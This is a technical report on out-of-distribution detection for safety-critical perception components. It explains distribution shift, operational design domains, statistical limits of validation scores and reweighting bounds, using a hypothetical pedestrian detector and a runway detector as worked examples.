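# Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety-Critical Perception: When a Validation Score Can Be Relied On

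## What a perception component is and when its input is out of distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of techniques for recognising, while a machine-learned system is in use, that an input is unlike the data its developers used to build it. Engineers want it most in systems whose errors can hurt people, such as automated cars, aircraft and medical robots. These systems contain a perception component, the learned part that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as the position of a runway or the meaning of a road sign. Developers usually justify relying on this component by measuring its accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. An assessor can learn a good deal from that score about how the component handles inputs resembling those examples, but little about how it handles other inputs.

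A hypothetical car has a forward-facing camera and a component that classifies each image by whether it shows a pedestrian in the car's path.

### From the camera to the brakes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In the invented car, the camera senses the scene as an image, and the perception component turns that image into a yes or a no. A planner combines that answer with the car's speed and position, predicts what could happen next and selects an action. A low-level controller then either applies the brakes or does not.

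A mistake at the second stage affects how the car drives. If the component outputs "no" while somebody is crossing, the car won't slow down, even if the planner works correctly. If it outputs "yes" for an empty road, the car brakes hard, even with traffic behind it. In this design the planner receives only the answer, so nothing after the component indicates that the image was odd. An OOD detector provides that information by scoring how unfamiliar each image is and raising an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

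### The data behind the component

Developers train a perception component on many images that people have labelled, instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. A learning algorithm adjusts the component's parameters to reduce the difference between its outputs and the labels. Developers divide the labelled images into a training set for fitting the parameters, a validation set for comparing versions and choosing settings, and a test set for a final measurement. In this report, "validation score" also covers the final test score, except where the difference matters.

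How they split the data matters a lot. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a component that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They split their images by runway, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training, 1,458 images of five others for validation, and 2,212 images of 79 more for testing. Images of the same runway look so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the validation set. The developers of the pedestrian component have the same problem with consecutive video frames, and would do better to split by street or by drive.

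All three sets are drawn from a distribution. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines a probability distribution as a function that describes how likely the different outcomes of a random variable are. Nobody can write this function down for camera images, as one can for a die, so it helps to think of a process that yields some images more often than others. Suppose the developers drove three cars through two cities from March to October, used one model of camera, discarded blurred frames and paid a firm to label the rest. The resulting images constantly show parked cars, occasionally show wheelchair users and never show deep snow.

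An input is in-distribution if this process could have drawn it, and OOD if it comes from a different process. Most learning methods assume that inputs in use will be independent draws from the same distribution as the training data, which is called the closed-world assumption. For a car sold to the public, this assumption fails fairly quickly.

### Four kinds of shift

Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its correct answer. Then $p(x)$ describes how often each image occurs, and $p(y|x)$ describes which answer is correct for a given image.

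In a **covariate shift**, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y|x)$ does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Contrast and brightness have changed, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. The causes they list include a camera that starts to blur, a mounting that wears and vibrates, more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads and imported to Britain. A covariate shift can also occur without any unusual images. If dusk images make up 2% of the training set but 40% of the inputs under a winter timetable, the development process could still have drawn each of those images, but it would have drawn fewer of them.

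In a **semantic shift**, the content changes. The usual case is an object of a class absent from training, such as a deer on the road. Dario and colleagues also count new attributes of known classes and unusual interactions between objects, which would include a person carrying a mattress that hides everything above the knees. A classifier with a fixed list of classes has no right answer for a new one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane. The pedestrian component does have a correct answer for the deer, "no pedestrian", but the car may still hit the deer when the component gives that answer.

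**Label shift** in its narrow statistical sense means that the answers change in frequency while the images belonging to each answer look the same as before. For example, when a car moves from a ring road to a street outside a school, a pedestrian is in its path in one image out of twenty instead of one out of five hundred. Researchers don't keep to this sense. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "label shift" and "semantic shift" for the same thing.

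**Concept shift** changes $p(y|x)$ but leaves $p(x)$ the same. Suppose the safety team decides to count people pushing bicycles as pedestrians instead of cyclists. The images don't change, but some of the old labels are now wrong.

A detector that scores one image at a time cannot catch a concept shift or a label shift in the narrow sense, because each image looks as familiar as before. Detecting these shifts requires counting over many images or having a person reread the labelling rules.

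### Operating conditions, familiar inputs and correct answers

Engineers often run together three sets of inputs that have different origins.

People write down the first set, the operational design domain (ODD), as the conditions under which the system is meant to work. In the automotive industry, where the term began, the ODD describes the conditions in which a whole automated driving system should operate safely. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, calls the whole system's conditions the "operational domain". It keeps "ODD" for a more detailed description at the level of the learned component, because system-level conditions are too coarse for choosing training data. For the invented car, "city streets, daylight, no fog" is a system-level description, while "pedestrians at least 40 pixels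 tall" is at the component level.

The in-distribution inputs follow from how the developers collected data, whatever the ODD document promises.

The model scope is the set of inputs on which one particular trained model is right. The term comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, who define it as

$$D_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

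where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all inputs, $f(x)$ is the model's output and $\Omega(x)$ is the truth. Retraining the model on the same data changes its scope and leaves the other two sets as they were. Nobody can list the scope in full, since that would take the true answer for every possible image.

Dario and colleagues draw both the in-distribution inputs and the model scope inside the ODD, partly overlapping each other. They acknowledge that this is a choice. In principle, the ODD and the in-distribution inputs have no fixed relation. In their own dataset, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (about 64%) satisfied the ODD when they checked the aircraft's position and attitude. They discarded the rest before training, so the diagram is accurate for their component.

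Hodge and colleagues define the ODD as a region C of the world, and M as the part of C that the model covers. Some of C lies outside M because the developers had too little data for it, or bad data. M also has gaps, labelled B, where the data were adequate but the learning went wrong. Hodge and colleagues count both the uncovered part of C and the gaps as OOD with respect to the model. Dario and colleagues, by contrast, classify a mistake on a familiar input as an in-distribution error rather than OOD.

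The disagreement affects which part is counted as having failed. Suppose the component misses a pedestrian in an ordinary daylight image and the OOD detector doesn't flag the image. On Hodge and colleagues' map, the detector missed an OOD input, whereas on Dario and colleagues' map, the detector was correct and the component failed. Once "distribution" means the process that produces the data, only Dario and colleagues' map is consistent, because it allows errors on in-distribution inputs, and a flaw in training doesn't change where an image came from.

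Four inputs show how the sets come apart. The two signs are examples that Hodge and colleagues use for a traffic-sign detector.

| Input | Inside the ODD? | In-distribution? | Inside the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare sign on a road the car is meant for | Yes | Depends on how the developers collected data | Often not |
| Chinese sign, car developed for Europe | No | No | Unknown, and nobody should rely on it |
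| Ordinary daylight image that the component gets wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foggy image that the component gets right | No, if the ODD excludes fog | No, if the data contain no fog | Yes |

Hodge and colleagues describe the rare sign as appearing in too few training images for the model to learn it, and they place it outside M. But if the collection process produced the sign even a few times, it is by definition in-distribution, though rare. It is OOD only if the process could not have produced it, for example because the developers never drove in the one region that uses the sign. An assessor needs the collection records to tell which case applies, because the sign itself doesn't show it.

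A component often gets foggy images right. The ODD for the runway detector requires clear daylight and no fog, but Dario and colleagues also tested it on images with artificial fog. At the heaviest setting, the detector was still right on about 71% of them, compared with about 80% without fog. Their diagram has no place for these successes because it keeps the model scope inside the ODD. They accept that a model can generalise beyond the ODD, but set such cases aside because, they argue, nobody should be giving it those images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports a similar result on radar images: an outlier detector flagged most of one dataset, while the classifiers remained accurate on it. An OOD detector is designed to flag unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the component gets them wrong.

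### Neighbouring fields with similar names

Someone searching for an out-of-distribution detector will find at least four other names for what looks like the same task. Yang and colleagues explain how the terms differ.

Anomaly detection defines "normal" and flags departures from it, without telling the normal classes apart. It covers changes in appearance, such as a scratch on a factory part, as well as changes in content. Novelty detection looks only for new classes, often because someone wants to learn from them. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to reject unknown classes while still sorting the known ones correctly. Outlier detection has no separate training stage. It picks out the unusual items from a dataset that is available in full, for instance when cleaning the data.

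OOD detection in the research literature is very close to open-set recognition. Yang and colleagues found that the two differed mostly in whether researchers built their tests by holding back some classes of one dataset or by adding a second dataset. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, conclude that the two have since merged. They also report that the definition of OOD has changed for detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For these detectors, an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named in words, regardless of the training data.

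In mainstream research, OOD means new classes. This matters for the pedestrian component because a method with excellent published results may never have been tested on fog, a dirty lens or a different camera. The OOD data in a paper's experiments are therefore a better guide to where its results apply than its title is. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that loose use of the term lets people believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made it only in limited cases.

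### Why single images have no sharp boundary

Not every image is clearly in or out of distribution. The distinction is clearest for new classes, since one can check whether the class was on the list. It is harder to draw for changes of appearance. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. As the brightness increased in steps, accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is unclear whether the images at the first step are OOD, since the classifier still gets four in five of them right and no step marks the point where one distribution ends and another begins.

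Measuring the distance to the training images doesn't remove the problem. Guérin and colleagues cite work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showing that, in data with as many dimensions as images have, a new image is almost never a weighted average of the training images. This is true of ordinary test images too, so on a strict reading only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution.

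*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) formulates the problem more cleanly, as a hypothesis test on a single sample. The test is whether the image $x$ came from the development distribution $P$ or from some other distribution $Q$. The detector computes a number $\phi(x)$ and declares the image OOD if the number falls below a threshold $\tau$. A person has to choose both $\phi$ and $\tau$. One image is also very weak evidence about which distribution it came from, because two distributions can produce the same image. For example, a street in a city the developers never visited may look exactly like a street in a city they did visit.

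Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that avoids the vagueness: a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user has fixed. This definition suits a weekly review of the fleet's recordings, but the car can't use it to judge the image it is currently processing, because the definition depends on accuracy over a whole set.

In practice, researchers by convention count the ordinary test set as in-distribution and some other collection as OOD. This can be wrong even when the images chosen as OOD look clearly unfamiliar. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of scanned documents, found that later studies had used receipts and business cards as OOD examples, although the collection already contained receipts under "budget" and business cards under "resume". The collection's creators had never published definitions of its categories,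 so the later researchers had no way of knowing this. Anyone who plans to test the pedestrian component with wheelchair users as OOD examples should first find out whether the labelling firm counted them as pedestrians.

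## What a validation score shows and why it assumes unchanged inputs

Suppose the developers report that the pedestrian component got 100 of 10,000 held-out images wrong, a measured error of 1%. That figure is exact for those 10,000 images, but an assessor cares about the error on images that nobody has labelled yet. Inferring that error from the measured one depends on conditions, some of which are harder to meet than others.

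### From a count of errors to an expected error

Let $P$ be the distribution behind the development data and $f$ the trained component. For each held-out image $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, let $Z_i$ be 1 if $f(x_i) \neq y_i$ and 0 otherwise. The measured error is the average

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i$$

The assessor wants to know $R_P$, the probability that $f$ errs on a fresh image from $P$. Langford (2005) calls this the true error in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* and points out that nobody can observe it, because $P$ is unknown. But if every test image comes from $P$, each $Z_i$ equals 1 with probability $R_P$, so the expected value of $\hat{R}$ is also $R_P$. If the draws are also independent, the variance of $\hat{R}$ is $R_P(1-R_P)/n$, so using four times as many images halves the standard deviation.

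$R_P$ is an average over everything $P$ produces, so common images dominate it. On a ring road where one image in five hundred has a pedestrian in the car's path, a component that always outputs "no" has an error of 0.2%. The share of pedestrians it misses is therefore worth measuring separately. The $n$ for that figure is the number of pedestrian images, which is only 500 if one in twenty of the 10,000 validation images shows a pedestrian.

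### How precisely 10,000 images fix the error

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average can stray from its expected value:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{R} - R_P| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$. For 10,000 images this is 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the true error $R_P$ is within 1.36 percentage points of the measured error. "95% confidence" means that if the team repeated the measurement many times with fresh test sets, the interval would contain $R_P$ at least 95% of the time.

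For a measured error of 1%, this interval runs from below zero to 2.36%, which is too wide to be much use. It is this wide because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. A narrower interval comes from the binomial distribution, which the number of errors in $n$ independent draws follows exactly. This exact interval contains every value of $R_P$ for which 100 or more errors and 100 or fewer errors each have at least a 2.5% chance. It runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends always using the exact binomial bound when each answer is simply right or wrong. For readers who want a formula, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes an interval based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. This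 interval is never wider than Hoeffding's, and here it runs from about 0.75% to 1.3%.

Many reports use a third method, the average plus or minus two standard deviations. Langford advises against it because a binomial distribution doesn't resemble a bell curve when the error rate is near zero. If the component makes no errors in the test, the method gives an interval of zero width, even though a finite test can't prove that the true error rate is zero.

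A component with true error $R_P$ gets $n$ independent images right with probability $(1-R_P)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nR_P}$. This upper bound falls to 5% when $R_P = \ln(20)/n$, or about $3/n$. If the component makes no errors on 10,000 images, the team can therefore be 95% confident that its true error is below 0.03%. If it misses no pedestrians on 500 pedestrian images, they can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 0.6%. To show an error below one in a million at the same confidence, the team needs about 3 million independent images with no mistakes. A single mistake raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

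One error per million images is a reasonable target for a camera component. At 30 images a second, the component gives 108,000 answers an hour, so even at that error rate it would make a mistake about every nine hours of driving. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites a limit for road vehicles of $10^{-8}$ failures per driving hour. That limit counts failures rather than wrong answers, and a wrong answer need not cause a failure, since the next frame or another sensor may correct it, but the gap is still wide.

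A test that is only just large enough is also a poor plan, because it can easily reject a good component. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) chooses the test size by weighing the risk of accepting a component that is too bad against the risk of rejecting one that is good enough. Suppose the limit is one error in a million images and the component's true error rate is half that. The component has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 3 million images without an error. A test of about 19.4 million images that allows up to 12 errors gives the same 95% confidence that a passing component meets the limit, and this component would pass it about four times in five.

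When the task is split among redundant subsystems, the car fails only if several of them fail together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) calculated that showing better-than-human driving performance by testing each subsystem separately would take at least 1.5 billion frames, even with correlations of only 0.01 between the subsystems' failures.

### Frames from the same drive

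The target of 3 million images assumes that the images are independent. A car records that many frames in about 28 hours at 30 frames a second, but consecutive frames show the same person on the same street in the same light. If the component misses that person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

Suppose the 10,000 test images are 100 frames from each of 100 drives, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between errors within a drive. The variance of the measured error is then $1 + 99\rho$ times what it would be for independent images. With $\rho = 0.5$ the factor is about 50, so the 10,000 frames give about as much information as 200 independent images. A measured error of 1% then corresponds to two errors in 200, and the exact interval becomes about 0.1% to 3.6%.

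One remedy is to treat each drive as a single unit. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this with the validation part of nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. The validation part has 6,019 frames from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. To compute its intervals, the paper draws 150 scenes at random with replacement, keeps all the frames it evaluated from each, recomputes the result, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the 2,000 results reflects the variation between scenes.

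Counting scenes instead of frames can change the conclusion. By the $3/n$ rule, 6,019 independent frames without an error would put the error rate below 0.05%, but 150 independent scenes would only put it below 2%. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) reports this problem for a detector that finds cars in laser scans. The paper set target limits on the share of accepted detections that are wrong. Neither nuScenes nor KITTI, another public driving dataset, contained enough independent recorded sequences to show that the detector met any of these limits.

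Treating each drive as a single observation is cautious, since frames from one drive are rarely identical. It may still not be cautious enough, because drives through one city in one week share weather and roadworks. An assessor can't judge this from the number of frames alone and should ask how many drives, days and places the frames came from.

### Scores after repeated tuning

The argument also requires that $f$ be fixed before anyone looks at the test images. Langford describes testing as a game between a learner and a verifier, in which the learner must commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples. Developers routinely break this rule with their validation set because they use it to compare versions of the classifier.

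If 100 versions of the component all have a true error of exactly 1%, their measured errors on 10,000 independent images will scatter around 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. If the versions err independently of one another, the lowest measured error will typically be about 0.75%. A team that selects that version and reports its score has not been dishonest, but the score is about 0.25 points below the true error purely by chance.

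If the team had fixed all 100 versions in advance, a larger test set would correct for this. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the required size for $T$ models as $\ln(2T/\delta)/2\varepsilon^2$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a precision $\varepsilon$ of one percentage point at 95% confidence, one model requires about 18,400 images and a hundred require about 41,500. But developers build version 12 after seeing how version 11 scored, and the formula does not hold when earlier test results shape later models. Drawing a fresh test set for each version restores the guarantee but requires about 4.1 million images for all 100 versions.

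It is less clear how much this matters in practice. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), choosing $k$ models adaptively can bias scores on $n$ test examples by up to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ if the models are chosen in advance. For 100 models and 10,000 images, ignoring constant factors, these are 10 and about 2 percentage points. The same paper reports that popular benchmarks have held up much better than the adaptive bound suggests after years of reuse, and attributes this to the similarity of the models. Models that make mostly the same mistakes have fewer separate chances to score well by luck.

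That is reassuring about benchmarks, but a safety argument shouldn't depend on it when the team can simply keep a final test set unused until the design is frozen. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, warns that once information from a test set has leaked to the modeller, it can never again be a true test set in the strictest sense. For a series of evaluations, it advises keeping several test sets and demoting each to a validation set after use. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) also gives an algorithm that lets analysts check many adaptively chosen models on one held-out set while provably avoiding overfitting to it.

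### Where the distribution enters

With money and discipline, a careful team can largely ensure that the test images are independent and the component stays fixed. The remaining condition is that every test image comes from $P$, which we assumed when we said that each $Z_i$ equals 1 with probability $R_P$. The interval and the $3/n$ rule therefore apply only to $R_P$. If the car meets images from another distribution $Q$, the relevant quantity is $R_Q$, and testing on more images from $P$ narrows the interval around $R_P$ without bringing it closer to $R_Q$. Langford calls independent draws from one distribution the only unverifiable assumption in his model and says that the strength of every result depends on it.

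This gap also appears in formal standards. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when a system performs inadequately even though nothing has broken. Patel and Jung observe that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes one environment, without specifying what holds in another.

Goldman and Tsotsos think the problem starts before deployment, when the images are collected. People who build image collections usually list some categories, sometimes set a number of images for each, and fill them from search engines or with a camera. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling, and it lacks the guarantees of random sampling. Goldman and Tsotsos contrast this with a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes for a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, the archive is a fair sample of that hospital's images, though not of any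 other hospital's. They conclude that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation, and recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead.

The diagnosis is right, but the conclusion seems too strong. A random split, by street for instance, makes the test set a fair sample of whatever the developers collected, so the score is a valid estimate of performance on data collected the same way. It doesn't show that those data represent what the car will meet on the road. Examining the model's decisions doesn't show this either, and gives no error rate. For a car, the nearest equivalent to the X-ray archive would be a random sample of drives from vehicles in service, which a manufacturer can't have before any are in service.

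### Reweighting the score for different conditions

If use differs from development in a known way, developers can sometimes correct the old score. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the component is wrong on image $x$. A covariate shift leaves $e(x)$ as it was and changes only the frequencies of the images, from $p(x)$ to $q(x)$. Then

$$R_Q = \int e(x)\,q(x)\,dx = \int e(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx$$

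The right-hand side is again an average over $P$, but with each image weighted by $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. Developers can therefore estimate $R_Q$ from the old test images by averaging $w(x_i)Z_i$ instead of $Z_i$, a method called importance weighting.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that a weighted version of a standard validation procedure is almost unbiased under covariate shift. In a simulation, they fitted lines to 150 noisy points and applied them to new points that lay mostly to one side of the training points. Choosing a tuning setting by the ordinary validation error gave an average squared error of 0.356 on the new points, compared with 0.077 when choosing by the weighted validation error. The best possible choice gave 0.069.

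In the dusk example, the share of dusk images rises from 2% in development to 40% in winter, so each dusk image gets a weight of 20 and each of the others a weight of about 0.61. If the component errs on 5% of dusk images and 0.9% of the rest, the ordinary score is about 0.98% and the weighted score, which requires no new images, is 2.54%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, however. The 10,000 test images include only 200 from dusk, with 10 errors among them, so the exact interval for the dusk error rate runs from about 2.4% to 9%. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is about 1,200 here instead of 10,000. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) notes that the weights often follow this pattern of many small values and a few large ones, so a handful of images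 can determine the result.

The team also has to obtain the weights. Sugiyama and colleagues assume in their proofs that the ratio is finite and known. The team could work it out for dusk from timetables and clocks, provided the dusk images in the collection resemble the dusk conditions the cars will encounter, but it could not do this for camera images in general.

For fog that the data lacked, the method breaks down altogether, because $p(x)$ is zero and the ratio has no value. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) states the requirement as a condition on support, the set of inputs that a distribution can produce: the development data must be able to produce every input that occurs in use. Without it, the error under $Q$ splits into two parts:

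$$R_Q = \int_{p(x)>0} e(x)\,q(x)\,dx \; + \int_{p(x)=0} e(x)\,q(x)\,dx$$

We can estimate the left part by weighting the test images. The right part can be anywhere from zero to the full share of such images in use, and no amount of data from $P$ can narrow that range.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which labelled data can't show which of two rules will work in use. A square is cut into four quarters, and the correct answer is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. All labelled points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, and all points in use lie in the other two. The rules "upper means 1" and "left means 1" both fit the labelled points perfectly, but in use the first is always right and the second is always wrong. Adding unlabelled points from use doesn't help to choose between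 them.

A pedestrian detector could have the same ambiguity. One version might recognise people by their body shape, while another relies on the sharp shadow at their feet. Both could score 99% on sunny streets, but fog removes the shadow that the second version needs.

### Bounds on the error after a shift

One can still ask how bad $R_Q$ could be. Subtracting the two errors gives $R_Q - R_P = \int e(x)\,(q(x)-p(x))\,dx$. Since $e(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, the difference is largest if the component fails on every image that has become more frequent and succeeds on every image that has become rarer. This worst case gives

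$$R_Q \leq R_P + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_B |Q(B) - P(B)|$$

where the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of images $B$. If the correct answers change as well, the bound needs an extra term for that, as in the first theorem of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their version also uses twice the total variation distance, so it is looser than necessary.

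The bound is valid but mostly unhelpful. Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The distance also includes differences that don't affect the component's error. If a new camera leaves a faint pattern that the old one didn't, some set of images includes everything the new camera produces and nothing the old one did, so the distance is 1. The bound then allows an error of 100%, even if the pattern doesn't change the component's output.

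Their better-known bound counts only differences that could affect a component of the kind in question. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all components that the training method could have produced. For any $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$, leaving out a term for the limited number of samples,

$$R_Q(f) \leq R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda$$

Half of $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the largest change between $P$ and $Q$ in how often two members of $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. The last term is $\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}}[R_P(h) + R_Q(h)]$, the combined error on $P$ and $Q$ of the component $h^*$ that minimizes it.

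The proof compares $f$ with $h^*$. On $Q$, the component $f$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on $Q$ exceeds their rate on $P$ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. On $P$, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these terms gives the bound.

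An assessor can estimate $R_P(f)$ using the labelled test images, and the divergence using unlabelled images from both distributions, because checking whether two components disagree doesn't require labels. But $\lambda$ contains $R_Q(h)$, an error under the new conditions, and measuring it requires labelled images from those conditions, which the assessor could use to test $f$ directly.

If $\mathcal{H}$ is large and flexible, $\lambda$ may well be small, since a person can recognise pedestrians in both clear air and light fog. But a flexible $\mathcal{H}$ also contains pairs of components that agree on clear images and disagree in fog, which increases the divergence. The omitted sampling term also grows, because it depends on the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 1,000, reducing this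 term to 10 percentage points takes about 60 million unlabelled images from each distribution.

Some developers train a network so that its internal features look alike for old and new images, and report the small divergence as evidence that the component will transfer. Johansson and colleagues show that this training can increase $\lambda$ unobserved, because it may discard the information that separates right answers from wrong ones. In their square, keeping only the left–right position makes the two sets of points look identical, and the component built on it fails everywhere in use. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) also says that there are no guarantees if the joint error is too large. Without labels from the new conditions, a small measured divergence is therefore weak evidence of safety.

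### The pedestrian component in fog

Let the component's true error on ordinary images be 1%, and let it err on 40% of images taken in fog, which the development data lacked. The 40% is invented, though Goldman and Tsotsos cite several studies in which classifiers did substantially worse on images from other datasets. If 2% of the images in use show fog, and the rest are distributed as before, the true error in use is

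$$0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 40\% = 0.98\% + 0.80\% = 1.78\%$$

This number is outside the developers' interval of 0.8% to 1.2%, and testing on a million more clear images would only narrow the interval, leaving the number still outside it. Foggy images make up one in fifty of the images but produce 45% of the errors.

The developers couldn't have calculated the 1.78% error, because they didn't know the 40% error rate on fog images. From the validation score and the share of fog alone, they could have said that the error lies between 0.98%, if the component gets every fog image right, and 2.98%, if it gets every one wrong. The total variation bound gives nearly the same upper limit, 1% + 2% = 3%. Even this range requires knowing the 2% share of fog, which has to come from weather records or fleet logs, not from the test set.

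| Share of fog in use | Error if 40% of fog images fail | Error if every fog image fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2% | 1.78% | 2.98% |
| 10% | 4.90% | 10.90% |
| 100% (a single foggy trip) | 40% | 100% |

The bottom row matters most to a pedestrian. Fog isn't spread evenly over the year's images, so on a foggy morning the component has an error rate of 40%, whatever the annual average. How much an OOD detector reduces the harm depends on which of these wrong answers it flags.

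A few labelled fog images would help far more than many clear ones. Suppose the team collects 100 fog images, each from a different drive, and finds 40 errors. The exact interval for the fog error rate is about 30% to 50%. If fog makes up 2% of use and the ordinary error rate is 1%, the overall error rate in use is between about 1.6% and 2.0%. Without the fog images, it could be anywhere from 0.98% to 2.98%.

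## Describing the operating conditions and measuring performance across them

A team can set out to collect fog images only if somebody has named fog as a condition that matters. The operational design domain (ODD) lists these conditions. Developers use it to decide what data to collect and how to break down the test results, and engineers can turn parts of it into checks that run while the car is driving.

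### Turning a landing approach into image properties

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works through an ODD for a runway detector. It starts with the aircraft rather than the image, using three parameters for the aircraft's position relative to the runway and three for its orientation, each with a permitted range.

| Quantity | Permitted range |
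|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway's direction | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

They call the region inside these ranges the landing approach cone. They had to keep narrowing the ODD as they designed the component. An object detector can't determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so they required that the aircraft be in only one runway's cone. The runway also had to be fully visible and carry the usual striped marking near its start. Labelling enough real images would have cost too much, so they generated images with Google Earth Studio. It can't render bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they also restricted the ODD to clear daylight with no clouds or rain.

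This last restriction comes entirely from the image generator, not from the task of landing an aircraft. Cappi and colleagues say that developers must take such restrictions back to the system level for negotiation, and an assessor should check that this was done. Otherwise an airline could schedule night landings that rely on a component developed without any night images.

So far the ODD describes flights, but the component receives images. Nobody can check a dataset against "all the images that could occur during a landing", although that is a correct translation of the ODD. Cappi and colleagues use geometry to give a more usable description. One standard matrix expresses the runway's corners in coordinates centred on the camera, and another projects them onto the image. Together, the matrices show where a runway can appear in the image, and how large it can be, for every permitted position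 of the aircraft.

A simpler formula is enough for the pedestrian component. An object of height $H$ at distance $d$ is about $fH/d$ pixels tall, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 and the car starts braking after half a second, then slows at 6 m/s² on a dry road. From 50 km/h, it stops in about 23 metres. A one-metre child at that distance is 43 pixels tall, so an ODD of "pedestrians at least 40 pixels tall" is just compatible with 50 km/h.

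On a wet road, where the car might decelerate at only 4 m/s², it needs 31 metres to stop, and the child is 32 pixels tall when the car has to start reacting. The team can then limit the speed on wet roads to about 44 km/h, or train and test the component on smaller figures. Either way, the ODD can't specify speed and road surface as separate ranges. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the runway work, handles a similar dependence by dividing the approach into three segments. It allows up to 30° of roll when the aircraft is more than 4.5 km away, but only 10° over the last 2.5 km.

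Weather is harder to translate. Cappi and colleagues suggest expressing it as ranges of contrast and brightness and justifying each range. This loses some information, since an image can have low contrast because of fog or because the car is facing a grey wall.

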